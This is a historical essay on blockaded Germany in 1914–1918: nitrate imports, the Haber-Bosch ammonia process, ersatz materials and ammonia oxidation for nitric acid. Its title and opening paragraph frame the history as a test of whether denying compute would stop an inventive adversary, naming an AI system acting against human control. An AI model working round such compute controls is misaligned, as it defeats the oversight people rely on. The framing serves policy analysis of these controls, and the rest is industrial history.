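# Synthetic nitrogen and ersatz materials in blockaded Germany, 1914–1918, and the case for denying compute

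## German imports, the blockade and the ways to meet a shortage

In the First World War the Allied navies cut Germany off from most of its overseas trade, including the Chilean nitrate, rubber, vegetable oils, copper and other goods that its army and population used. Germany learned to replace some of these with goods made at home, most famously ammonia, which the Haber-Bosch process made using nitrogen from the air. For others it found substitutes, or *Ersatz*, often of poor quality, and it covered much of the remaining shortage by taking goods from its farms and civilians. AI developers now train and run their systems with compute, which is processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. The German case raises the question of whether an inventive adversary, either a state or an AI system acting against human control, would find a way round being denied compute.

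Chemists had worried for years before 1914 about the supply of Chile saltpetre, the sodium nitrate mined in the Atacama Desert. The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the deposits might run out within 20 or 30 years and leave the world short of bread. In the summer of 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald described the military danger in a newspaper article. "Without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless," he wrote, as translated in Travis (2015), *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. He argued that if a great power closed Chile's few harbours, that alone would leave its opponent almost unable to fight.

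Germany lost access to Chilean nitrate in 1914 and fought until November 1918. But Ostwald's 1903 warning was about a war that broke out "today", and it was probably right for that year, because nobody was yet fixing nitrogen from the air profitably on an industrial scale.

### Fixed nitrogen and the other imports

Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air, but strong bonds hold its atoms together in pairs, and crops cannot use it in that form. They need fixed nitrogen, meaning nitrogen in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate, which they take up through their roots and build into protein. Every harvest removes some of it from the field, so farmers have to replace it with manure or fertiliser to keep up the yield.

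Explosives makers also need it, to make nitric acid. They treat toluene, glycerine or cotton with the acid to produce TNT, nitroglycerine or guncotton. This attaches groups of nitrogen and oxygen atoms to the molecule, so the explosive carries its own oxygen along with its fuel and can turn into hot gas in an instant, without any air. Practically every explosive fit for military use depended on fixed nitrogen, as the historian Sandro Fehr notes in the saltpetre chapter of Vaupel (2021), *Ersatzstoffe im Zeitalter der Weltkriege*, a collection of studies from the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Before the war manufacturers made their nitric acid mainly from Chile saltpetre and sulphuric acid. So the army and the farms both relied on imported saltpetre, and a shortage made them compete for it.

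Fehr estimates that German producers could have met at most 57% of the country's demand for nitrogen compounds in 1913, leaving at least 43% to be imported. Most of the domestic share, about 50% of demand, was ammonia that coking plants and gasworks recovered as a by-product of heating coal. They could not produce much more of it without also making more coke and gas. The cyanamide process, which fixes nitrogen with heated calcium carbide, could supply about 4% of demand, and the new Haber-Bosch process a little over 3%. These figures include hardly any military demand. After August 1914 the army's needs multiplied, and farmers wanted more fertiliser to make up for the food that no longer came from abroad.

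Germany also imported all its natural rubber, having no rubber trees of its own. It imported 97% of its vegetable fats and oils in 1912 and 1913, according to Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020), because farmers had switched almost all their oilseed land to sugar beet. Livestock ate about 6 million tonnes of imported fodder a year. Vaupel lists many metals for which Germany relied partly or wholly on foreign supply, including copper for the electrical industry and manganese for steelmaking. But Germany had plenty of coal, rock salt, potash, lime, clay and water, and a strong chemical industry that had been turning coal tar into dyes and drugs for decades.

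### How the blockade tightened

Within a week of the outbreak of war, the German merchant fleet had disappeared from the oceans. Of its roughly 1,500 ships, Kramer counts 245 captured by the Allies, 1,059 in neutral ports and 221 able to sail only in the Baltic. Mines, submarines and coastal guns made it too dangerous to patrol close to German harbours, so the British and French set up a "distant" blockade from the English Channel to Norway. At first, under the contraband list of August 1914, arms and explosives were banned outright, but food and fuel were banned only if they were bound for the armed forces. A list of 23 December added more materials for making explosives.

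A German squadron under Admiral Maximilian von Spee interrupted nitrate shipments from Chile and defeated a British force off Coronel, on the Chilean coast, on 1 November 1914. On 8 December a stronger British squadron sank most of Spee's ships at the Falkland Islands, and Britain controlled the nitrate trade from then on. Germany took 32.9% of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913, 23% in 1914 and none from 1915 to 1918, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. Spee's brief success mainly threatened Allied shipments. It can have done little for German supply, since Germany had no merchant ships left to carry the nitrate home.

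In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a military area, where its submarines would sink merchant ships. Britain answered with a full blockade, under an Order in Council of 11 March to stop "commodities of any kind" from reaching or leaving Germany (The London Gazette, 1915). Goods could still reach Germany through its neutral neighbours. In roughly the first year of the war, exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars to 5.8 million, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from 20 million to 104 million, almost exactly the amount that Germany had lost. From the middle of 1915 the Allies pressed the neutrals to import no more than they had before the war. The Dutch went on selling Germany their own food and replacing it with imports from overseas, until Britain persuaded them to accept limits in the autumn of 1916. The United States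 entered the war in April 1917 and imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands in July. By 1918 German imports had fallen to a fifth of their pre-war volume.

The blockade tightened slowly from 1914 to 1917, giving Germany time to adapt while some goods were still arriving, and this limits what the blockade can prove. British naval planners had expected economic pressure to hurt Germany eventually, but not quickly. The naval historian Nicholas Lambert argued in 2012 that Britain had planned to knock out the German economy quickly, but Kramer finds little evidence for this, and the slow tightening fits the older view better.

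Kramer also points out that much of what German writers called the blockade was the Allies' refusal to sell. Almost half of Germany's oilseeds had come from the British Empire, and almost half of its imported bran from Russia. Those supplies would have stopped even if the seas had been open. Chile, however, was neutral and would have gone on selling nitrate, so Allied warships were what cut off that supply.

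### No stockpile, and the War Raw Materials Department

Germany had laid in no reserves for a long war because its generals, like almost everyone else, expected a short one. Chancerel (2015), in *Raw Materials*, finds that the war plans of most belligerents largely ignored economic mobilisation. German officials had considered food, and in memoranda written between 1912 and 1914 the Reich Department of the Interior concluded that the country could feed itself. In December 1914 a group of experts, the Eltzbacher commission, reported that Germany imported only 20% of its calories, but 42% of its fats, and could hold out for many years if people changed their eating habits. Few people had noticed how much of Germany's domestic industrial production consisted of finishing imported raw materials.

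The first move came from private business. Wichard von Moellendorff, who worked for the electrical company AEG, urged Walther Rathenau, a leading figure there, to take the problem to the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn. Falkenhayn told Rathenau to set up an office to deal with it, the War Raw Materials Department (Kriegsrohstoffabteilung, or KRA), and put him in charge. Travis dates the appointment to 13 August 1914. Rathenau ran the department until March 1915.

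The department seized scarce materials and decided who should have them. It created 25 corporations to buy, store and distribute these materials, each responsible for a group of goods such as metals, chemicals, wool or leather. Industrial firms held the shares and fought one another for control because, as Chancerel notes, shareholders got lower prices and other advantages. The state also signed contracts for new factories, offering credit and guaranteeing to buy the output at a fixed price. Companies that had just lost their export markets had good reason to accept.

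In September the German advance failed at the Marne, and the armies dug in. They were soon firing four to six times as much ammunition as the planners had expected. By the following spring every belligerent had run short of shells, but the Allies could import the raw materials to make more. Germany had prepared almost nothing, but it acted fast. On 17 September 1914, five weeks after Rathenau's appointment, the department met with military purchasing officers and with makers of explosives, chemicals and fertiliser. Fehr reports that those present agreed there was a saltpetre shortage. They decided to seize more stocks, found a war chemicals corporation and build factories for nitric acid.

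### Ways to meet a shortage

The quickest way to replace a lost import is to use stocks and captured goods. When the Belgian army retreated from Antwerp in the autumn of 1914, it left behind more than 20,000 tonnes of Chile saltpetre. Travis calls the haul substantial, while Fehr describes the captured quantities as slight. Their disagreement is easier to judge in tonnes of nitrogen (t N). A tonne of saltpetre contains about 0.155 t N, so the Antwerp stock held some 3,100 t N. The only Haber-Bosch plant then running, which made 30 tonnes of ammonia a day at 0.82 t N per tonne, would have needed about four months to fix as much. The stock was valuable in a crisis, but it could be used only once.

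A country can instead reduce its need for a material by saving it or doing without. A factory may use less of it in each product, or the state may forbid some uses and ration the rest. Germany rationed ordinary consumers to 100 grams of fat a week in 1917 and 70 grams in 1918. Such measures take effect at once and need no invention, but somebody has to bear the loss.

Recycling recovers a material that has already been used. In 1916 the chemical company Bayer patented a way to capture acetone vapour, which factories had been losing to the air, on activated carbon and then release it for reuse. The recovered acetone was as good as new. Wool recovered from rags was worse than new wool, because the machines that tore up the rags also broke the fibres, and the new cloth wore out sooner. A country can only recycle material it once had, and some is lost each time.

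Ersatz in the strict sense begins when something new takes the place of the usual input. Otto Goebel, an engineer and economist, had sat on a commission that the Prussian War Ministry set up in 1915 to assess its economic measures. In 1930 he defined ersatz in a war economy as the replacement of customary manufacturing materials or processes by novel or unfamiliar ones. Vaupel adopts this definition but finds it too much an engineer's view, and she widens it to four categories:

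- alternative raw materials, such as gypsum in place of sulphide ores as a source of sulphur
- alternative working materials, such as aluminium alloys in place of copper
- alternative basic chemicals, such as ethylene glycol in place of glycerine
- alternative finished products, such as margarine in place of butter

She adds that a substitute counts as ersatz only if some outside event, usually a political one, has disrupted the normal supply. Otherwise, every switch to a cheaper or better material would count.

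Vaupel's categories sort substitutes by where they enter production. Goebel's phrase "materials or processes" contains a distinction that is more useful for judging whether a blockade will work. A substitute material is a different substance put to the same use, while a substitute process is a new way of making the same substance. The saltpetre shortage produced both. German miners replaced their usual explosives with chlorate explosives, which contain no nitrogen but are unstable and dangerous to handle. Fehr finds that the army used the related perchlorates only to stretch ordinary explosives, in aerial bombs, hand grenades and mines, and that this did little for overall supply. The substitute process was to burn ammonia in air over a catalyst and turn the resulting gases into nitric acid. This was the same compound as nitric acid made from saltpetre, so users noticed no difference.

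A substitute material causes problems for everyone further down the supply chain, who may have to rebuild machines, redesign products and put up with poorer results. With a substitute process, most of the difficulty stays inside one industry, where a few expert firms can work on it, though they usually need a large new plant and a good deal of coal or electricity to run it.

Finally, diversion moves a scarce input from one use to another without creating new supply, as when Germany took fixed nitrogen from fertiliser and gave it to the explosives factories. The Allies did something similar with their much larger supply. According to 1914-1918-Online, a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports went into powder and explosives before 1914, and almost four-fifths did during the war. Diversion can make a substitution look more successful than it was, since the guns may keep firing partly because farms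 are getting less nitrogen.

### Several shortages at once

A government rarely chooses just one of these responses. When cotton and wool ran short, German manufacturers made clothing from wood-pulp paper yarn, which they had previously used for goods such as sacks. The clothes scratched and washed badly, and people hated them. Women and children gathered nettles for their fibres, but never enough to matter much. Mills recycled more rags. Artificial silk was the most promising substitute. German firms had been making it from wood cellulose since 1899, but coal and basic chemicals were scarce too, and output stayed far below the plans. Soft staple fibre, also made from wood cellulose, could be spun into warm yarn, but it reached large-scale production only in the early 1930s.

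Vaupel concludes from cases like this that most wartime ersatz predated the war. Germans had turned to chicory coffee and beet sugar when Napoleon shut out British trade between 1806 and 1814, and nineteenth-century industry had added many cheap imitations for poorer customers. Chemists rarely developed usable substitutes from scratch during the war, because the work normally takes years and often decades.

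The other lesson is that one shortage leads to others. A chemical industry can usually make a given product by more than one route, but it has fewer options when many inputs run out together, since each replacement uses something else. For example, farmers needed copper for the sprays that protected their crops, and sulphur, which they also used against pests, was going into gunpowder. The chemist Hermann Staudinger had been trying since about 1910 to work out the structure of the active ingredients in pyrethrum, an insect powder that Germany imported from Japan, so that he could make them artificially. This was much harder than he had expected, and he gave up in the 1920s. American and British chemists resumed the work a decade later, and the first synthetic version went on sale in 1950.

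## Making ammonia from air: the Haber-Bosch process in 1914

Synthetic ammonia, unlike synthetic pyrethrum, was ready when Germany needed it. Fritz Haber, a chemist at the technical university in Karlsruhe, began work on it in 1904 and at first made only a trace in the laboratory. In September 1913, less than eleven months before the war, the chemical company BASF opened the first factory, which ran day and night.

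### Yield against speed

The process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two of ammonia, and the reaction releases about 92 kilojoules of heat for every 28 grams of nitrogen it uses. The reaction also runs backwards, with ammonia breaking up into nitrogen and hydrogen. The mixture eventually reaches an equilibrium, where ammonia forms and breaks up at the same rate, so waiting longer yields no more of it.

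Forming ammonia gives off heat, so a hot mixture holds less of it at equilibrium than a cool one. But in a cool mixture the reaction is extremely slow, and as Chemguide's *Core Chemistry 14* points out, a high proportion of ammonia is no use if the gases take several years to reach it. When Haber and his colleague Gabriel van Oordt passed the gases over iron at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, only about 0.005% of the mixture turned into ammonia. In 1905 Haber still thought burning nitrogen and oxygen together in an electric arc was the more promising way to fix nitrogen.

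A catalyst speeds up the reaction in both directions without changing the equilibrium, so the manufacturer can run the reaction fast enough at a lower temperature, where the equilibrium yield is higher. Higher pressure also increases the yield, because four volumes of gas become two when ammonia forms, and compressing a mixture favours the side that takes up less room. LibreTexts' *The Haber Bosch Reaction Can Be Surface Catalyzed* explains this as a case of Le Chatelier's principle.

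The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the mixture starts with three parts of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and let x be the fraction of ammonia in it at equilibrium. Then, if the gases behave ideally,

x / (1 − x)² = c × P

where P is the pressure and c is a number that depends only on the temperature and falls as it rises. Haber estimated that x would be 8% at 600°C and 200 atmospheres, or 200 times the normal pressure of the air. The left-hand side is then 0.08/0.92², or about 0.095. At one atmosphere it would be 200 times smaller, and x would be only about 0.05%. At the same temperature, then, the high pressure multiplies the yield by about 170.

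Even if the gas reaches equilibrium, at 8% ammonia, only about 15% of the starting mixture reacts in one pass over the catalyst. If 14.8 of every 100 volumes (25 of nitrogen and 75 of hydrogen) react, they form 7.4 volumes of ammonia and leave 85.2 volumes unchanged, so ammonia makes up 8% of the resulting 92.6 volumes. Throwing away the unreacted 85% would waste a great deal of expensive hydrogen.

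Haber dealt with the low yield by sending the gas round in a loop. The apparatus cooled the mixture as it came off the catalyst, drew off the ammonia as a liquid and pumped the remaining gas back with fresh gas to replace what had reacted. If 15% reacted on each pass, about 80% of a batch would have reacted after ten passes. The quick cooling also stopped the ammonia from breaking down again.

### Haber's apparatus

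Others had come close before him. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald told BASF that he had made ammonia from its elements over iron wire. The company asked a young chemist, Carl Bosch, to check the method, and he found that the ammonia had not come directly from the two gases. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier, after whom the principle is named, patented a process using pressure and a catalyst in 1901 but gave up when his apparatus exploded.

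Haber turned to high pressure partly because of a dispute with the physical chemist Walther Nernst. Nernst had found a way to calculate equilibria from measurements of heat, and he argued that Haber's yield of 0.005% was too high. Haber repeated the work at about 30 atmospheres and confirmed his earlier results. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, counts three occasions, besides their long public debate, when Nernst spurred Haber on.

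On 6 March 1908 BASF signed two contracts with Haber, one for the electric arc and one for ammonia. Haber had told his prospective partners that he needed machines that state funds alone could not buy. The ammonia contract gave him 8,000 marks and 10% of the net profits. BASF was at first more interested in other methods, and its research director, August Bernthsen, continued to prefer the arc into the summer of 1909.

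Haber's assistant Robert Le Rossignol, from Jersey, designed and built the ammonia apparatus. It stood less than a metre high and contained all the main parts of the later factories: a steel vessel for the catalyst, a heat exchanger in which the outgoing gas warmed the incoming gas, a cooler for the ammonia and a pump to keep the gas moving. Le Rossignol also devised a cone valve that could control hot gas at 200 atmospheres. KIT's *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit*, a history from the successor to Haber's university, says that no such valve had existed before.

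In early July 1909 Bosch came to Karlsruhe to see Haber's ammonia synthesis work, with the chemist Alwin Mittasch and the mechanic Julius Kranz. A bolt gave way under the pressure, and Bosch went home before the repair was finished. Mittasch and Kranz stayed and saw liquid ammonia begin to drip on 2 July. Le Rossignol kept a sample in a sealed glass tube and gave it to the Science Museum in London more than 40 years later, according to the Science Museum Group's *Sample of Haber's Synthetic Ammonia, 2 July 1909*.

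The results agreed fairly well with Haber's estimate. His American patent with Le Rossignol, reproduced by Today in Science History, gives a yield of 8% by volume at 175 atmospheres and about 550°C. Fehr's chapter in Vaupel puts the output of the 1909 apparatus at about 80 grams of ammonia an hour, or just under two kilograms a day. The first factory would make ten thousand times as much ammonia a day.

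Bosch took charge of the expansion. In his Nobel Lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932), he described three problems that the company tackled at the same time: obtaining cheap hydrogen and nitrogen, finding a good, durable catalyst, and building a vessel to hold the reaction.

### Replacing osmium with iron

Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a rare metal that manufacturers used in light bulbs. Bosch put the world's supply at a few kilograms, Johnson at several dozen and Fehr at up to about 100. Any of these amounts would have been too small for a large industry. Osmium also reacts with air to form a poisonous vapour, and some air always gets into an industrial plant. Uranium worked too, and BASF could have bought more of it than osmium, but it was expensive, and water or oxygen ruined it.

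Mittasch therefore looked for a cheaper catalyst. His colleague Georg Stern built a small test vessel that held about two grams of catalyst, and BASF eventually kept 24 of them running day and night. Pure iron had performed poorly, but in November 1909 a sample of magnetite, an iron ore, from Gällivare in Sweden gave an unusually high yield. Further tests showed that the ore worked because it contained small amounts of other metal oxides, such as alumina and magnesia, which Mittasch called promoters. By January 1910 he had a mixed catalyst that did about as well as osmium.

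Haber was surprised, and wrote to BASF that year that he had tried pure iron hundreds of times and that impure iron now worked. According to a BASF patent of April 1910, the reaction takes place on the surface of the metal, and the added oxides probably form a fine skeleton inside the iron that keeps this surface from deteriorating in the heat.

The number of experiments became famous, but accounts of it differ. Travis gives more than 2,000 tests before the company settled on promoted iron, while Bosch and Johnson give a total of about 20,000. Both figures can be right. Johnson reports that the laboratory could test 50 to 100 materials a week, so it could have tested at most about 2,700 between the demonstration in July 1909 and Mittasch's success in January 1910. Most of the 20,000 must have come later, as the chemists improved the catalyst and found out what poisoned it.

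Theory was little help in choosing the materials, so Mittasch had to make and test each mixture. Johnson thinks that no university could have done this on such a scale. Fehr notes that the iron catalyst allowed Germany to run the process without a catalyst that it could get only from abroad, a wartime benefit that nobody at BASF had planned. A process that used osmium would have made Germany depend on another scarce material.

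### A vessel for hot hydrogen

The first production vessels were steel tubes with walls about 30 millimetres thick, which BASF heated from outside. Bosch had them put in a reinforced concrete chamber, well away from the rest of the works. Two tubes ran for 80 hours each and then burst. Bosch later remarked that if he had filled them with osmium, the world's supply would have been lost.

Bosch first suspected nitrogen, because chemists knew it could form a brittle compound with iron, but analysis found none in the damaged steel. He then examined the metal under a microscope, a method few chemical engineers knew but one he had learned when he started out as a metallurgist. Ordinary steel owes its strength to carbon. At high pressure and temperature, hydrogen seeps into the vessel wall and combines with this carbon to form methane, which cannot escape and cracks the steel from within. The best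 catalysts needed at least 400 to 450°C, and at that temperature a carbon-steel vessel would last only hours or days.

BASF looked for a metal that could protect the steel, but hydrogen either destroyed the candidates or passed through them. Copper was worse than iron, and in one test it became completely permeable to gas after 40 hours.

Bosch solved the problem in February 1911 by accepting that hydrogen would get through the vessel wall and building the wall in two layers. A thin inner tube of soft steel, which contains very little carbon, held the gas, and a thick outer jacket of ordinary steel withstood the pressure. The small amount of hydrogen that seeped through the inner tube ran along grooves on its outer surface and escaped through holes in the jacket before it could build up enough pressure to do damage. The inner tube still became brittle in time, but it did not break apart because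 the jacket supported it on all sides. On 5 March 1911 BASF tested a four-metre converter of this type, and the results were good enough for the company to order a full-size one.

The outside heating then caused another fault. Steel weakens as it gets hotter, and the jackets buckled and cracked. The concrete chambers contained a series of heavy explosions, but the repairs cost so much that they threatened to make the whole process unprofitable. BASF moved the heating inside the converter, letting in a little air to burn some of the hydrogen. Despite the apparent danger, Bosch reports no explosions in the converters in more than ten years of using this method. Later the engineers found that a large enough converter with good heat exchange needed no continuous heating, because the reaction itself gave off enough heat to make up for the losses.

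### Hydrogen and continuous running

Twenty tonnes of ammonia contain about 3.5 tonnes of hydrogen, which fills about 40,000 cubic metres at ordinary pressure. BASF had used hydrogen left over from making chlorine for its early tests. It examined every known way of producing hydrogen on a large scale and found that each was too expensive or made gas that was too impure.

The company settled on coke and steam. Steam passing over red-hot coke produces water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide:

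C + H₂O → CO + H₂

At first BASF separated the two by cooling them until the carbon monoxide turned liquid. It then developed a catalyst of iron and chromium oxides over which the carbon monoxide reacts with more steam:

CO + H₂O ⇌ CO₂ + H₂

Carbon monoxide in the gas reacted with steam to form carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. Washing with water under pressure removed the carbon dioxide, and a copper solution took out the remaining carbon monoxide, which would otherwise have poisoned the ammonia catalyst. The nitrogen came from liquefied air. The main raw materials were therefore coal, water and air, all of which Germany had at home.

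The compressors gave trouble for years. Existing machines, which compressed air for mine locomotives and air-liquefaction plants, could run for half a day at most without stopping. A small leak of air hardly mattered, but leaking hydrogen cost money and could explode. After any stoppage the plant took hours to return to normal, and Bosch thought its profitability depended entirely on smooth, continuous operation. By 1932 his company had 3,000-horsepower compressors that ran for six months at a time. It also had to invent many of the instruments that recorded temperatures, gas flows and impurities inside the sealed system.

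### Oppau in August 1914

In 1911 BASF had a pilot plant that made about 30 kilograms of ammonia a day. On 9 September 1913 it started up a factory at Oppau, three kilometres north of its main works at Ludwigshafen on the Rhine. The factory, which had converters eight metres tall, made 20 tonnes of ammonia a day at first and soon reached 30. BASF turned the ammonia into ammonium sulphate and sold it as fertiliser.

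The Oppau plant was a feat of engineering, but it supplied only a small part of Germany's nitrogen. Its output of 20 to 30 tonnes of ammonia a day comes to about 6,000 to 9,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Fehr puts peacetime demand at around 225,000 tonnes a year, so the plant could cover between 2.7% and 4% of it. That fits his estimate of a little over 3% for 1913, though actual deliveries that year were lower because Oppau only opened in September.

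The factory still broke down often, and it could barely compete on price. Nitrogen in BASF's fertiliser cost more to produce than nitrogen from the cyanamide process, and some gasworks and coking plants could recover ammonia for half as much. The Haber-Bosch process used less energy per tonne of nitrogen than any other way of fixing it from the air, but in 1914 this was not enough to make it cheap. Oppau also made no nitric acid, because BASF had yet to turn ammonia into acid on an industrial scale.

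In August 1914 Germany had a working process, a factory that had been running for almost a year, and engineers who had already made most of the expensive mistakes, but the process had not yet produced much ammonia.

### What the war added

BASF developed the process to make money. Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, describes two commercial pressures behind the German research. Monopolies controlled the supply of Chilean nitrate, and the big dye companies were looking for new products. BASF was used to waiting for returns, having spent 17 years developing synthetic indigo. When Oppau opened, Haber and the company argued over how to calculate his 10% share. He expected about five pfennigs per kilogram of ammonia. BASF wanted to pay him two, based only on what the new process earned beyond its older methods. They later agreed on a fixed sum per kilogram.

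The military uses were publicly known. Ostwald had written about them in 1903, and Haber mentioned the explosives industry in a lecture in 1910. But the army seems to have taken little notice. When Bosch met War Ministry officials in Berlin in the first months of the war, he had to explain to them how manufacturers made explosives and why they needed nitric acid.

Fehr distinguishes the invention of the process from innovation, by which he means developing it into something that could succeed on the market. He places the invention before the war and argues that the wartime shortage gave the decisive push to innovation. Travis goes further, suggesting that without the war synthetic ammonia might have stayed no more important than many other new processes of the time. That is probably too pessimistic. By 1914 BASF had built a commercial factory, raised its output by half and found a method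 that used less energy than rival methods. It would very likely have kept improving the process, though more slowly and with attention to the price of saltpetre.

The war removed that limit. The government needed fixed nitrogen at almost any price, so it supported the expansion of Oppau and later a second works at Leuna. By 1918 the process was producing 94,000 t of nitrogen a year, about ten times what Oppau could make before the war. Bosch said in 1932 that BASF had perfected the process so quickly partly because the war had isolated Germany.

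Money could not have shortened the earlier years of development so easily. Four years and two months passed between the demonstration in Karlsruhe and the opening of Oppau. If BASF had first seen Haber's apparatus in August 1914 and worked at the same pace, it would have opened its first factory in October 1918, a month before the armistice. A desperate government would surely have sped up the work, and BASF could have built several designs at once. But some of the faults appeared only after long running, and a larger budget would not have revealed them much sooner.

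The Allies' experience is a rough check on this. Britain, France and the United States did most of their early research on rival ammonia processes between 1916 and 1918, and according to Travis they were still struggling to make those processes work in the mid-1920s. They knew the synthesis was possible, but BASF had restricted what Haber could publish, and his printed 1910 lecture left out the iron catalyst. However, the Allies could still buy nitrate from Chile, and after the armistice they had less reason to hurry. A blockaded country with BASF's engineers would probably have been faster.

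## Nitric acid from ammonia before the saltpetre ran out

Even a much larger ammonia plant at Oppau could not have kept the guns supplied in 1914, because explosives makers needed nitric acid. Ammonia contains only nitrogen and hydrogen, so its nitrogen first had to be combined with oxygen. Chile saltpetre already contains nitrogen and oxygen in the right form, so acid makers only had to heat it with sulphuric acid and collect the vapour. The Germans mixed ammonium nitrate with TNT to stretch the supply of TNT, but ammonium nitrate also required nitric acid, which provides half its nitrogen.

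### The munitions crisis of 1914

By the end of 1914 the army was using far more ammunition than it had forecast. Fehr (2015), in *Energie für den Krieg*, repeats a claim by Otto Goebel that on some days the troops fired more than in the whole Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Some in the German leadership feared losing the war simply for lack of munitions.

Estimates of how much nitrogen this would take kept rising. Travis gives an early calculation of at least 12,000 tonnes of explosives a month, some 20 times peacetime output. TNT is about 18.5% nitrogen, so 12,000 tonnes would contain about 2,200 t N, not counting factory losses. In November 1914 explosives makers needed 20,000 tonnes of saltpetre, or 3,100 t N. For 1915, Fehr's chapter in the Deutsches Museum collection puts the army's needs at about 55,000 t N, or nearly 4,600 t N a month.

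The saltpetre already in German hands could delay a shortage for some time. The Antwerp haul would have covered the explosives makers' needs for November, or just under three weeks at the 1915 rate of about 150 t N a day. Haber believed in late 1914 that the stocks in hand were about 14,000 tonnes, which would have lasted two weeks at the same rate. These figures support Fehr's description of the captured saltpetre as slight, at least for a war that would last years.

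### Why chlorate explosives stayed marginal

Chlorate and perchlorate explosives needed no nitric acid, because these salts can supply the oxygen. Factories made the salts by electrolysis and mixed them with a fuel such as mineral oil or wood flour. Germany had its own rock salt and potash, so the blockade did not prevent their production.

Chlorate mixtures were too unstable for shells, which have to survive transport, months of storage and the shock of firing. According to a history of the Swiss explosives industry cited by Fehr, armed forces bought chlorate explosives during the war because they could get nothing better, and some of these caught fire spontaneously in supposedly safe depots. Mines and quarries could put up with the danger because they were short of ordinary explosives and could use the material under more controlled conditions.

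Perchlorate became less dangerous when mixed with nitro compounds such as TNT, so the army could use it to stretch its ordinary explosives. But making those compounds still required nitric acid. The army also kept the mixtures out of gun shells, probably because of the shock of firing. Fehr concludes that nobody found a suitable substitute for nitric acid or for the explosives made with it. Germany therefore had to find another way to make the acid.

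The most direct way to make nitric acid was the electric arc, which needed no ammonia but used far too much electricity. Fehr counts only two small German works, which opened at Rhina in 1915 and Zschornewitz in 1916 and never contributed much to supply. That left ammonia, which Germany's coking plants and gasworks already produced in large amounts.

### How ammonia becomes nitric acid

Ammonia can burn in two ways. Left to itself, it mostly turns into nitrogen gas and water:

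4NH₃ + 3O₂ → 2N₂ + 6H₂O

This is a disaster for the manufacturer, because it returns the nitrogen to the form it had in the air and wastes all the work of fixing it. The useful reaction produces nitric oxide:

4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

A suitable catalyst makes ammonia burn to nitric oxide much faster than to nitrogen. Unlike the ammonia synthesis, this process needed no high pressure or recycling loop, because the chemists only had to keep the ammonia from burning to nitrogen.

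Travis describes a mixture of air with 7 to 10% ammonia by volume. The reaction gives off about 909 kilojoules for every 68 grams of ammonia, so once the operators had heated the catalyst to start it, it kept itself hot. The gas then cooled, and the nitric oxide took up more oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide:

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

The two steps together use 1.75 volumes of oxygen for each volume of ammonia. At 10% ammonia, 100 volumes of mixture need 17.5 volumes of oxygen and contain about 19. A richer mixture would soon run short of oxygen and could also explode.

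Finally, the nitrogen dioxide dissolved in water:

3NO₂ + H₂O → 2HNO₃ + NO

Two-thirds of the nitrogen ends up in the acid. The rest comes out as nitric oxide, which can react with oxygen and pass through the water again.

The acid from this last step was too weak for making explosives. Boiling could not concentrate it beyond about 68%, because at that strength the acid and water boil away together in the same proportion. Until well into 1915 manufacturers turned the weak acid into sodium nitrate, which they dried and treated with sulphuric acid, as they did with nitrate from Chile. BASF then found a shorter method. It ran the weak acid and strong sulphuric acid down a tower packed with rings while steam rose from below. The sulphuric acid held back the water, and concentrated nitric acid left the top as vapour.

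### A catalyst without platinum

Wilhelm Ostwald, who warned in 1903 about Germany's dependence on saltpetre, had already developed the first industrial method of oxidising ammonia. He worked it out at Leipzig in 1900 and 1901 with Eberhard Brauer, using platinum as the catalyst. His original industrial plant made only about 100 tonnes of acid a year (Hunt, 1958, *The Ammonia Oxidation Process for Nitric Acid Manufacture*). A mining company built a larger one in 1908 at Gerthe, in the Ruhr, to use the ammonia from its coke ovens. Travis puts its output in 1911 at 1,495 tonnes of acid. Even if that was pure acid, it held only about 330 t N, a little over two days of the army's needs in 1915.

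The Gerthe plant showed that the method worked, but a hundred more like it would have needed a great deal of platinum. Most of the supply had come from the Ural Mountains in Russia, now an enemy, so Germany would still have depended on a blockaded import.

BASF had worked on ammonia oxidation since 1900, at first with platinum as well. In the autumn of 1913 Bosch had Alwin Mittasch look for a cheaper catalyst. Mittasch's group tested some of the catalysts left over from the ammonia experiments of 1909, and Fehr reports that mixtures of iron oxide and bismuth oxide stood out by the spring of 1914. Travis dates the success to July, when Mittasch and his colleague Christoph Beck arrived at an iron oxide catalyst with a promoter. The two dates may refer to different stages, since the tests went on for a long time and led to a mixture that also contained manganese oxide. BASF called this mixture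 *Braunoxyd*, or brown oxide, and it seemed to work as well as platinum.

The iron-bismuth catalyst was also easy to make. Bosch, Mittasch and Beck describe the method in *Manufacture of oxids of nitrogen*, an American patent they applied for in February 1915. The chemist dissolves 45 parts of iron nitrate with one or two parts of bismuth nitrate, adds ammonia, filters off the solid that forms, dries it a little, cuts it into small cubes and heats them slowly. When a mixture of ammonia and air passes over the cubes at about 700°C, at least 90% of the ammonia regularly turns into oxides of nitrogen.

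Brown oxide's one serious fault was that it wore out quickly. BASF went back to platinum after the war, though a few plants used the wartime catalyst until 1951. Other German firms never gave platinum up. By 1918 the dye company Hoechst was making 375 tonnes of pure acid a day with platinum, while BASF made 140. So Germany eventually found enough platinum for a large industry. But Hoechst opened its main plant with platinum gauze only in February 1918, after the armistice with Russia, when the metal may have been easier to get. The iron catalyst was more useful in 1915 because firms could make as much of it as they needed straight away.

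### Bosch's promise to the War Ministry

In late August 1914 Bosch told Haber that he did not expect to expand Oppau much in the near future. The munitions crisis changed this within weeks. The conference of 17 September called for new nitric acid factories, and by the end of the month the Prussian War Ministry had ordered BASF to start building a large ammonia oxidation plant as fast as it could. On 30 September Bosch attended the first meeting of the new war chemicals corporation, where officials asked him for more ammonia as well.

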